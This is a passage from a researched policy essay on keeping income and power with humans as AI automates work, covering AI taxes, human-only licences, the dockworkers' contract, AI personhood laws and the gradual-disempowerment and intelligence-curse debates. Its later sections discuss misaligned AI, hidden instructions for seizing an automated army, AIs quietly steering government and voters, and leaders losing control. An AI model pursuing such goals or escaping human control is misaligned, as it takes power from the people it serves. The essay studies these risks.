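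Closing the market to a firm that dodges tax also becomes a weaker threat as people buy a smaller share of what machines make. The threat is serious if people buy half of the output, but if they buy 4% and machine-run firms sell the rest to one another, the firm can do without human customers.

Chips give governments more leverage for now. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips to some rivals, and Davidson thinks that such a bloc, which has more than half of world output, could extend these controls. Governments could use the same controls against a country that refused to tax AI, since it couldn't build an automated economy without chips. This leverage would last only until other countries learned to make chips, and Davidson considers it unrealistic to keep foreign engineers from ever getting a chip or robot to take apart. If he is right, copying would make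 it harder for one tax haven to dominate, but it would also help havens escape an embargo.

Control over energy gives states less leverage because energy sources are so widespread. Any sunny country can generate solar power, and oil producers are well suited to hosting data centres. An agreement that left out the Gulf states would fail to cover a major location for them.

Trammell and Patel see a "tenuous hope" in AI itself. AI systems might detect cheating faster than human inspectors, which would bring punishment sooner. They might also make threats more credible. A government that promises to cut off trade with a tax haven may back down when its own exporters complain, but an AI administering the sanctions under fixed instructions could impose them anyway. Davidson suggests that AI could also help members of a trading bloc commit never to break away.

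Today's monitoring is much slower. Countries still judge for themselves whether their minimum-tax laws meet the common standard, and other governments are only now starting to review them, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). Negotiators proposed the minimum tax in 2020, and it took effect in 2024. If capital doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold in that time. Faster inspection won't help unless negotiations also speed up, and AI could speed up the lawyers on the other side too. Monitoring also wouldn't help against a state as powerful as the United States was in 2025, which publicly refused to comply from the first day.

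### The cost of policing and Bostrom's argument

An agreement between states on taxing AI would cost money to run even if it worked. The European Union has spent a decade building rules against corporate tax avoidance. According to *More Is Not Always Better*, by Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, the rules closed some channels for shifting profits, but the extra revenue appears limited next to the added complexity and the cost to businesses. Inspectors who had to follow AI-run firms across every country, and perhaps beyond, would need considerably more money and staff.

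Those costs add to the disadvantage the tax itself creates. Suppose a group of countries holds the human share at 50% against a 10-point growth gap, so that its economy grows 5 points more slowly than an untaxed one. An untaxed rival state with an economy a hundredth the size would catch up after about 92 years. If policing costs the group another point of growth each year, the rival would catch up after about 77 years.

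The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such competition could destroy what people value. People spend much of their time and money on art, humour, play and company, which do little to help them multiply. Some future minds might be able to copy themselves, and those that gave up such things and put everything into growth would outnumber the rest. Without any restraint they would eventually account for nearly everything, even if nobody intended it. They could be complex and highly capable yet lack whatever humans care about, possibly including conscious experience. David Duvenaud similarly says in an interview with Rob Wiblin that evolutionary pressure by default selects for beings that like "growth for growth's sake".

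Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards so that agents who live in valuable ways do not lose out. A heavy tax on fast-growing AIs, used to support humans, would be one such policy. A country that adopted it alone would fall behind the countries that didn't and eventually have little influence. Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy would work, and that it would need a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Either one, if strong enough to protect everyone's payments, could also stop them.

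The strength of the argument depends on how long the arrangement has to last. A group of countries with most of the world's chips, customers and output could probably tax AI for several decades without including everyone, since a small rival would need that long to catch up at the growth rates above. If the gap in growth rates were 50 percentage points, the 92 years would shrink to 18. To preserve the human share indefinitely, the group would need the power to stop outsiders from growing, which is already much of the power that Bostrom describes.

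Duvenaud also argues that any party in power would face the same pressure, whatever its voters wanted. His claim is too strong for a country with a wide lead, which can accept somewhat slower growth. It fits better where several countries are closely matched and fear each other's armies.

Expansion into space would make coordination much harder. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an industry in orbit could in principle grow far larger than everything on the ground. Davidson thinks that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources first. An untaxed company or an autonomous AI could do the same. Once it could make its own chips and generate its own power in space, it would no longer depend on anything that governments on Earth could withhold.

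## Rules that reserve work and property for humans

A country may be unable to tax machines heavily because their owners would move them abroad, but it can still decide who may certify a house sale, treat a patient or unload a ship on its territory. Rules that reserve such work for humans can move income to people without any tax.

### How a rule creates income

Suppose AI could certify a house sale for $5, but the law requires a human notary and allows a town only ten of them. Each notary can handle 500 sales a year, or 5,000 in total. People want to make more sales than that, so they bid the fee up to $400. The notaries would have done the work for $150, so the other $250 is rent. Customers pay the notaries $1.25 million a year in rent, none of which appears in the government's accounts.

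This rent depends as much on the limit of ten notaries as on the ban on machines. If any adult could become a notary, newcomers would enter until the fee fell to about $150. In an economy with almost no other paid work, people might accept much less, and the fee would keep falling. A rule that shuts out only machines therefore keeps pay high only if the reserved work takes up a large part of the hours people are willing to work.

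In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asked why American oil refiners had obtained quotas on imported oil instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. He argued that new refiners would have appeared to claim part of any subsidy. He therefore expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to seek control over entry.

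The same reasoning leads to a different result for humanity as a whole. Nobody can become human to collect a payment, so paying every person would not attract new claimants as a subsidy to refiners would. By Stigler's logic, people in general should prefer taxes and cash payments, which cost the rest of the economy less, while a single profession should prefer a rule that keeps others out. Even cash payments need one protective rule, a definition of who counts as a person. If AIs that can copy themselves counted, they could claim the payments too, and each human's share would shrink with every copy.

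### Who can obtain such a rule

Mancur Olson argued that small groups win because their members are less tempted to let others do the work. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to ten companies. Each gains $100 million, so one of them would profit from spending $50 million on lobbying even if the other nine paid nothing. If the same $1 billion were split among eight billion people, each would gain about 12 cents, which is too little for anyone to spend an evening lobbying. Stigler mentions a way around this problem that Olson had elaborated, in which a lobby also sells its members something useful. A trade association can refuse insurance or training to anyone who doesn't pay, but it is hard to think of a service that an association of all humans could withhold from non-members.

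Stigler thought that large groups could still influence politicians through their votes. He argued that the political system carries out the strongly felt wishes of majorities and many strongly felt wishes of minorities, but disregards the weak preferences of both. A majority that feared for its livelihood could therefore get protection without being well organised. In his data on American licensing, large occupations generally obtained licences earlier than small ones. This evidence is thin. Stigler admitted that his results were not robust, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses.

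Opposition from customers is a bigger obstacle to humans winning such rules than the size of humanity. Veterinarians, who served livestock farmers, were the only occupation in Stigler's sample with a well-defined set of customers, and they obtained licences later in states with more livestock. He found the same pattern when railway companies tried to hold back trucks, a new technology that was taking their freight. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. States where farmers owned many trucks set looser limits.

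People who depend on cheap AI doctors or lawyers would be in the same position as those farmers. As machines do more of the work, the sellers of any reserved service become a smaller minority, and almost everyone else would save money if the rule ended. Humans might agree on a payment to everyone much more easily than on reserving any particular job.

### Licences and human sign-off

Occupational licences, whose forerunners were medieval guilds, are the oldest protective rules still in wide use. Stigler compared ten licensed American professions with seven unlicensed ones in 1960 and found that the licensed group earned $8,741 on average and the unlicensed group $5,768. Most of this 52% gap reflects other differences, because the licensed group had more schooling and, Stigler assumed, had earned more even before licensing. Registered nurses needed a licence but earned only $3,850. The economists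 Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger later used a 2006 survey to compare similar workers and estimated that a licence raised pay by about 15%, roughly as much as union membership.

That premium comes from keeping out other people, who are about as good at the work and need a similar wage. Keeping out machines that do the same work for a hundredth of the price could be worth far more to the licence holder, and would cost customers far more too. The 15% is therefore a poor guide to how much a human-only licence could raise pay, and no country has yet tried such licences on a large scale.

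Most recent American laws on AI in health care restrict the use of professional titles but don't reserve the work itself for humans. Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned developers from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, and people can sue over violations, according to LexBlog (2026). California has extended its ban on falsely claiming a health-care licence to AI companies, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. Under both laws, a chatbot can still counsel people if nobody presents it as a licensed professional. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred AI from giving therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists can use it for supporting work.

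Required human sign-off is a milder form of protection, in which a machine may do most of the work but a person must approve the result. Ohio's House Bill 525 would require a human provider to decide on diagnosis and treatment in mental health care, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026). How much income such a rule protects depends on how long an approval takes. If psychiatrists used to spend five hours on each patient and now spend ten minutes reading an AI's assessment, one psychiatrist can do the work of thirty, leaving no work for the other 29.

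Stigler also noticed that occupations serving a national market, such as engineers and college teachers, were unlicensed or only partly licensed. If such an occupation raised its pay in one state, the work would move to others. Software is available in every state, so a state that reserves therapy for humans has to stop its residents from talking to chatbots run from elsewhere.

### The dockworkers' contract

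The strongest limit on automation now in force is a contract between a union and its employers. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Nearly 99% of voting members then approved a six-year agreement, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). It covers 24,000 workers who handle containers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas (FreightWaves, *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*). The top hourly wage rises from $39 in September 2024 to $63 in October 2029.

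The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' group, bans fully automated terminals, defined as "devoid of human interaction", until 30 September 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. An employer who wants other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, the question goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The union therefore cannot veto most machines, but it can delay them and bargain over how many people run them. An employer found to have broken these rules pays $10,000 a day, and workers may walk out if it refuses to admit the violation.

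Employers can still automate a good deal. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, cranes at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, travel part of their route with no human input, and workers lift and place the containers by video, so one person can handle several cranes. The new longshore contract lets cranes already in use continue as before. For yard cranes installed later, it requires at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time. Local bargaining determines staffing when a terminal is serving only ships.

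The employers argue that machines created work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers a year with older equipment. With modern cranes, its volume and working hours both nearly doubled. This claim comes from one party to a negotiation, and the cranes still needed operators. It also depends on trade growing as fast as the machines' productivity, or on the terminal taking traffic from other ports.

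An older clause in the contract is closer to a tax. Since 1960, shipping lines have paid the union's members a royalty of $1 a ton on container cargo that no member packed or unpacked, to compensate dockworkers for the hours of work they lost to containers. The lines agreed to a second wage royalty of $1 in 1977. Both rates are unchanged, and inflation has taken about nine-tenths of the 1960 dollar's buying power, but growth in container traffic has made up for much of this. A fixed fee can keep its value if it applies to something that grows, but a fixed fee on human hours would soon be worth very little.

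### When a reserved task keeps its share of spending

Machines can multiply and human hours cannot, so a service that only people may provide will become dearer relative to everything AI makes. As with land and energy, its share of total spending then depends on how readily buyers switch away. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, the percentage by which the relative quantity bought falls when the relative price rises by 1%. If the human service becomes *R* times dearer relative to AI output, spending on it relative to spending on everything else changes by the factor

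*R*^(1 − *σ*).

If *R* is 100, relative spending rises tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5, doesn't change at an elasticity of 1, and falls to a hundredth at an elasticity of 2.

The table shows this for a reserved service that starts with 10% of all spending. People supply the same hours throughout, and AI output grows until the human service is 100 times as expensive.

| Elasticity | Growth of AI output | Human service's share of spending | Growth of total output | Growth of income from the service |
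|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 53% | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | 10% | 63-fold | 63-fold |
| 2 | 10,000-fold | 0.1% | about 8,100-fold | 90-fold |

The rows describe economies at different stages, because AI output has to grow much more to make the human service 100 times more expensive when buyers switch easily. Even so, providers of the service can have a high income with a small share of spending. In the last row, the providers receive almost none of the economy's spending but earn 90 times as much as before.

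The first row shows the case in which the rule preserves the human share, but it greatly reduces output. AI output has grown tenfold, while total output has grown only 5.3-fold because the human service limits all production. However many machines the economy added, its output could never exceed ten times the starting level. If the legislature let machines do the reserved task as well, output could grow tenfold immediately and keep growing. The better a rule protects the human share, the more everyone else gains by repealing or evading it.

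Lawmakers can influence the elasticity by how they write the rule. If a law requires one human signature for every house sale, the only way to use fewer signatures is to sell fewer houses, so *σ* is low. A law that reserves therapy for humans allows more substitution, because people can still confide in a friend, read a book or use a foreign chatbot. A compulsory signature can also make buyers pay for human services they don't want. An autonomous AI might never want a human barista, but if it had to buy a human signature for every contract, some money would flow from the machine economy back to people.

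### How ride-hailing bypassed the taxi medallion

New York City has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937. Each taxi needs a transferable permit called a medallion. In 2014 there were about 13,600 medallions, and they sold for more than $1 million each. An investor who wanted a return of 8% a year would pay that price only if the medallion brought in at least $80,000 a year beyond the costs of running the taxi, and passengers paid this rent through their fares.

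Only medallion cabs could pick up people who hailed a ride in the busiest parts of Manhattan. Other drivers could carry passengers who booked ahead, under a cheaper licence that the city issued without a cap. The two services were quite different while booking meant a phone call and a wait. After Uber came to New York in 2011, booking took a few seconds on a phone, and a booked car became a close substitute for a hailed one. By 2018, some medallions sold for less than $200,000. Ride-hailing does not explain the whole fall, because lenders had pushed up the earlier price by letting drivers borrow heavily against their medallions.

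The city never repealed the medallion holders' right to street hails in central Manhattan, but the right lost most of its value once passengers no longer needed to hail. In August 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, but by then there were several times as many of these cars as yellow taxis, and medallion prices stayed far below their peak. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans for indebted owners, so taxpayers ended up supporting a group that the rule was meant to support.

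Many of the people who lost money had never profited from the rent, because a driver who paid $1 million for a medallion had already paid the seller for the value of those future fares. Human-only land would work the same way. The notary who owns a field that only humans may own could sell it at a price that included decades of expected protection, and the buyer would bear the loss if the protection failed. The price would at least indicate how long investors expected the rule to last.

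The medallion rule protected one way of providing a ride, and the new service met the same need in a different way. People could similarly avoid a law that requires human notaries for house sales by having a company own the houses and trading shares in the company. Legislators could extend the rule to share sales, but AI systems that are better at finding gaps than legislators are at closing them would soon find another one.

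### Permits for robots and computing power

Permits for building machines are harder to bypass because they limit the machines themselves, not one kind of work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes Larsen and colleagues' plan for tradable permits, which comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A, in which China and the United States lead a group of countries that delays superintelligence until 2040 and limits how fast AI-run industry grows.

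In the scenario, the countries let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States caps robots at 80 million, and a permit for one costs about $200,000, according to quotations in a LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. At that price, every ten million permits would raise $2 trillion, or nearly $6,000 for each American. Americans need the dividend because only 8% of them still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan.

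The high price of a permit is a rent that the cap creates, just as the medallion's price was. The human share depends on who receives this rent. If the government auctions the permits, the public receives it. Oil refiners got their import quotas for free, and Stigler reports that small refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use while the largest got 3.8%, because small firms had political influence out of proportion to their output. If a government gave robot permits to existing AI companies according to their past production, the companies' owners would collect the rent.

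The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly and considers it the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. He thinks $200,000 is a low estimate of the permit price. A higher price would increase both the dividend and the reward for building robots in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer computers roughly doubled, the plan's designers would consider capping those as well, or redesigning the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

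### Laws against AI personhood

Four American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, and several others have considered doing so. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces most of this history. Tennessee's law followed in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

| State | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | No legal personhood for AI | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
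| Tennessee | "Person" in state law excludes AI and machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 but did not become law |
| Ohio | No personhood, property or company office for AI | In committee |
| Kentucky | AI does not count as a person | Requested for the 2027 session |
| Delaware | Companies run entirely by AI | Draft bill for the session starting in January 2027 |

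The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has the most detailed terms. It would bar AI systems from owning land, patents, bank accounts or digital assets, and from being appointed as a director, officer or manager of a company. Everything an AI generated or managed would belong to the "person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation. Those could be three different parties, and the bill does not specify which of them would own the profits. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the committee that has to approve it. In November he told News 5 Cleveland that none of his committee's AI bills was ready for a vote (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*).

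These laws would matter for the human share of wealth, because an AI that cannot own anything or enforce a contract will find it harder to build up wealth of its own, but nobody designed them for that purpose. Representative Cody Maynard wrote the Oklahoma bill so that companies could not blame AI for accidents, such as a crash by a self-driving car, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He has since said that he may bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Washington state bill responded to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

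Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies, is considering the opposite. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that the state's proposed "Artificial Intelligence Company" would need no directors, managers or employees. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court at its AI's direction. A person or another company would have to own it and supply its capital, but would not be liable for its debts unless the capital was inadequate or the owner used the company for fraud or other lawbreaking. The companies would start in a trial programme, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

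In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, supporters say such companies are coming anyway and Delaware should shape the rules, while critics see no plan for dealing with the harm the companies might do. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, warned Delaware's governor that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

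If one state allowed AI-run companies, that could be enough for them to operate across the country, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal government. An AI-run company formed in Delaware could probably do business in Ohio even if Ohio law didn't allow AI directors. Gervais and Nay made this point in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (2023), before the Delaware plan existed. They added that some states already allow a limited liability company to exist without members, for instance after they have all died. Nay now heads Norm AI, the company that announced the plan with Delaware's secretary of state.

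### Owners and signatories without control

A law can require every asset and decision to be in a human's name without giving that person any control. The Ohio bill could have this result, and the Delaware plan would openly set it up, with the owner supplying the capital and the AI running the business.

The simplest reason a required signature can become a formality is lack of time. Suppose a bank officer spends ten minutes on each loan that an AI recommends. If the number of loans grows a thousandfold and the number of officers stays the same, each loan gets 0.6 seconds. The other reason is that the AI may have better judgment than the officer. If the AI is usually right, an officer who overrules it will usually be wrong, and the bank will notice. He would do better to approve every loan it recommends, and he would then be paid only for his signature. That might be an acceptable way to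 give people an income, but it would not give them any control over the decisions.

The dockworkers' contract shows that drafters can guard against this. One person watching a hundred cranes would satisfy a rule that required only some human interaction, but for new yard cranes the contract requires the operator to control the cargo's vertical and horizontal movement. The union can call for an audit by an outside firm, and it has people on site who can see what is happening and workers who can stop the port. A notary who signs electronic contracts between AI-run companies has none of these advantages.

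Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, want the law to require control by a natural person (a human, not a company). They also want AI systems registered and their decisions written in a form that people can read in court. They fear that almost any right granted to AI will lead to more rights until humans are disempowered, and they count allowing machine-only companies as granting a right. Others defend property rights for AI, arguing that they would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Requiring human control is sounder than only banning AI personhood, since it addresses who directs wealth as well as who holds it. But it would be much harder to enforce, because a court would have to investigate whether the person understood what he approved, not just look up an owner's name.

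### The case on grounds of safety and accountability

Protective rules usually cost the public more than the protected group gains, as Stigler held. Defenders reply that many of these rules are also useful, and the economist Sam Peltzman partly agrees. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that rules with real health or safety benefits can still shut out competitors. American drug approval keeps out ineffective medicines, but large firms can afford it far more easily than small ones. A legislator who reserves surgery for human surgeons may therefore sincerely care about patients, but the rule will benefit surgeons whatever the motive.

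The safety argument holds only while people do the work better than machines, or at least catch machines' mistakes. If AI surgeons came to kill fewer patients than human ones, the same argument would support removing the humans. Lawmakers could set a date for reviewing whether protective rules are still justified. The Regulatory Review suggests that laws on AI personhood should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report should trigger a review. None of the laws and bills it examined includes either provision. It suggests these measures because AI might one day be conscious, but expiry dates could also reduce the human share, since each renewal would give better-funded opponents a chance to end the protection.

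Accountability is a more durable reason for reserving work for humans, because it does not depend on machines being worse than people. Somebody harmed by an AI needs a person or company to sue. The Ohio bill would make the owner or user responsible for harm, and a developer could not escape liability just by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Kentucky's planned bill has a similar aim in criminal cases, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. But making somebody liable for a machine does not require that person to do its work. One insured owner can be liable for a million robots, so accountability would preserve very few jobs.

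## Who would keep the taxes and rules in force

A legislature can repeal a tax on AI, or a rule that reserves work for humans, as easily as it can pass one. Every budget would have to fund the former teacher's monthly payment for as long as she and her descendants needed it, and every future legislature would have to preserve the notary's monopoly. Both would depend on people in power continuing to care about citizens whose work nobody needs.

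### Why governments look after their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state without anybody seizing it. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff government offices and fight in wars. As AI took over these functions, governments would have less reason to respond, even if elections went on as before.

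Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. Suppose a state spends $120,000 on a girl's schooling, which raises the taxes she pays by $5,000 a year over a forty-year career. The state gets back $200,000, but it would get back nothing if machines did all the work. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but a government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for them.

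The need for soldiers has also spread power. Drago and Laine cite a study by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was later used to arm a large part of the population, and both power and wealth became more evenly spread. Armed drones could concentrate them again, because the owner of a drone factory would need few soldiers.

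Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, so he has to keep them content. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that he could do without them if AI that obeyed him did their work. The people who built an automated army could also take it over with hidden instructions, and a private group might build its own.

These incentives alone do not determine what governments do. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have great inertia. The best evidence of how strongly such incentives affect governments comes from countries whose governments already get their revenue from something other than their people's work.

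### What oil states suggest

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource, usually oil. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" once governments depend on taxes from AI companies, and they suggest watching government revenue for signs of it. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

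Irwin and colleagues use the same comparison to argue for their token tax, and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Oman's record contradicts this. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

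Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers try above all to stay in power, so they share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine are not reassured, because a regime that has bought off its people can return to repression when the danger passes. With AI, it could also spot nearly every threat early and put down an uprising with drones.

Norway did much better without any threat of revolt. It had been a stable democracy with a capable, honest civil service since 1905, long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

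That finding is the most hopeful part of the comparison, at least for democracies that develop advanced AI. But Norway was a mild test, because oil supplies less than a third of the government's revenue and the government still needs Norwegians to do most of the country's work. No democracy has yet had a government that needed almost none of its people.

The resource curse looks worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train people for them, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. On the other hand, an AI economy can keep growing, while an oil field can't. If supporting everyone costs 20% of output today and output grows a hundredfold, the same support will cost 0.2%, and even an indifferent ruler might pay that to avoid trouble. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded clinics and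 didn't provide them.

### Living on what the state collects

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson suggested that people could tax what AIs earn. Kulveit replied that taxes and property rights both depend on the state to enforce them, so people who live on taxes and investments rely on the state more than workers do. This puzzled Davidson, who thought people already depend completely on the state to protect their property.

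David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that wages limit the damage. A worker can keep earning if the government seizes her savings, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Someone who earns $60,000 and receives a $6,000 benefit would lose an eleventh of her income if the government abolished the benefit, while the former teacher would lose all of her income if it abolished hers. Davidson pointed out that many people will also own capital, but the quarter of Americans with no wealth would be in the teacher's position.

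Kulveit also doubts that collecting money in people's name gives them a say over it. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in those customs and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it. Citizens could likewise lose their say over a "Citizen's Dividend" if AI systems in the finance ministry drafted the tax law, advised the ministers and decided what the state could afford.

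Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power by drift, since Parliament fought them for it and beheaded one. This is a fair point about how kings fell, but Kulveit's example still shows that a tax office can keep its name for centuries while coming to serve someone else.

### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

Davidson accepts much of the argument, agreeing that states would lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour had no value, and that power could end up with a few capital owners, executives and officials. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he denies that those few would then lose power too, unless their AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its designers did not intend. He says the most convincing versions of the argument rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that a future in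 which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of these.

He argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI advisers were honest, these people would learn well in advance that competition was making them lose control. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement to slow down. He asks for a concrete account of how such a small group would fail to save itself.

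One of Kulveit's co-authors gave the example of a leader who might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI would do as it pleased with his domain. Once some leaders took such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind. Kulveit thinks the head of a state or large company often serves it more than he controls it. He expects AIs in government to serve the institution, with officials approving whatever the systems recommend. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals.

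Davidson has the stronger case about the people at the top, provided that honest advisers exist and leaders listen to them. But he also accepts the argument about the incentives of states, and those incentives are enough to put the former teacher's payment at risk.

### Votes, pensions and the power to disrupt

*How to Count AIs* answers more simply that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Elections may well continue, but governments might stop doing what voters want.

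Trammell and Patel argue that voters should find redistribution easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work and enterprise, and they would no longer need to. Voters also regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. A surgeon can say that she will see fewer patients if her tax rate goes up, but someone who inherits a fleet of robots can't make that argument. He can still threaten to invest abroad, so Trammell and Patel's argument applies more to voters' willingness to tax than to governments' ability to do so.

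Voters might also stop supporting the taxes and rules. Kulveit argues that whoever produces culture shapes what people prefer. He notes that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts have influenced American political debate and even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are. AIs that own nothing could persuade voters to repeal a tax in the same way. Davidson replies that humans would own the AIs that produced the content, but an owner who wanted the tax repealed would welcome the result.

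Trammell and Ho note that states already support the old and the disabled, and they explain why taxpayers keep funding that support. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes pay for the courts that force him to comply. They keep paying because the same courts would punish them if they stopped. This mechanism can keep the rich paying taxes indefinitely, but it does not determine who gets the money, because if all the taxpayers agreed to stop supporting pensioners, none of them would be cheating. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that people may want a stronger guarantee.

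Trammell and Patel suggest that "real power" may consist in being necessary for production or "in being sufficient for destruction". People who can no longer strike might still be able to cause serious harm, and AI may spread that ability by making it easier to engineer biological weapons. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid him would be committing a crime, but they consider that a political obstacle, not a technological one. They want a system in which people have enough power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this power to exercise, which people used to get through work and now have to seek out.

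The possibility of blackmail with a virus shows that useless people are not necessarily powerless, but it has serious problems as a plan. A virus would kill the blackmailer's neighbours along with the rich, so his threat is hard to believe unless he doesn't care, and people who don't care are especially dangerous to arm. The surveillance that Drago and Laine fear would also find him. A milder form of disruption, such as the ability to switch off some machines, would avoid most of these problems.

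Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful. They want developers to build AI that helps people do their jobs, to give everyone access to it, and to strengthen democratic institutions. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to steer technology so that human labour remains a bottleneck forever. They seem right about the long run if machines can eventually do every essential task. Drago and Laine's approach could still prolong the period in which people have the bargaining power to arrange something more lasting.

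### When AI companies do the capturing

AI companies can also bend public rules to their own benefit, and they fit Stigler's account of capture much better than humanity does.

Their lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put their combined spending at $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. Its total is more than the sum of the reported figures because the companies use different accounting methods. These are still ordinary sums for large technology companies. Google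 regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

The three companies lobbied on subjects including export controls, children's online safety, copyright and competition law. Infobae and UA.News do not list a tax on AI among the subjects. The closest to one was a bill that would make data-centre developers pay electricity costs that households now pay. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that the industry lobbies for government support as much as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A company that wanted lower taxes might not need to oppose an AI tax openly, because it could defend existing tax deductions for new equipment with few voters noticing.

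Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that AI companies lobbied Congress to ban state rules on AI but failed. They have had more success keeping federal rules voluntary. At the White House on 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the deal "morally binding", according to Infobae.

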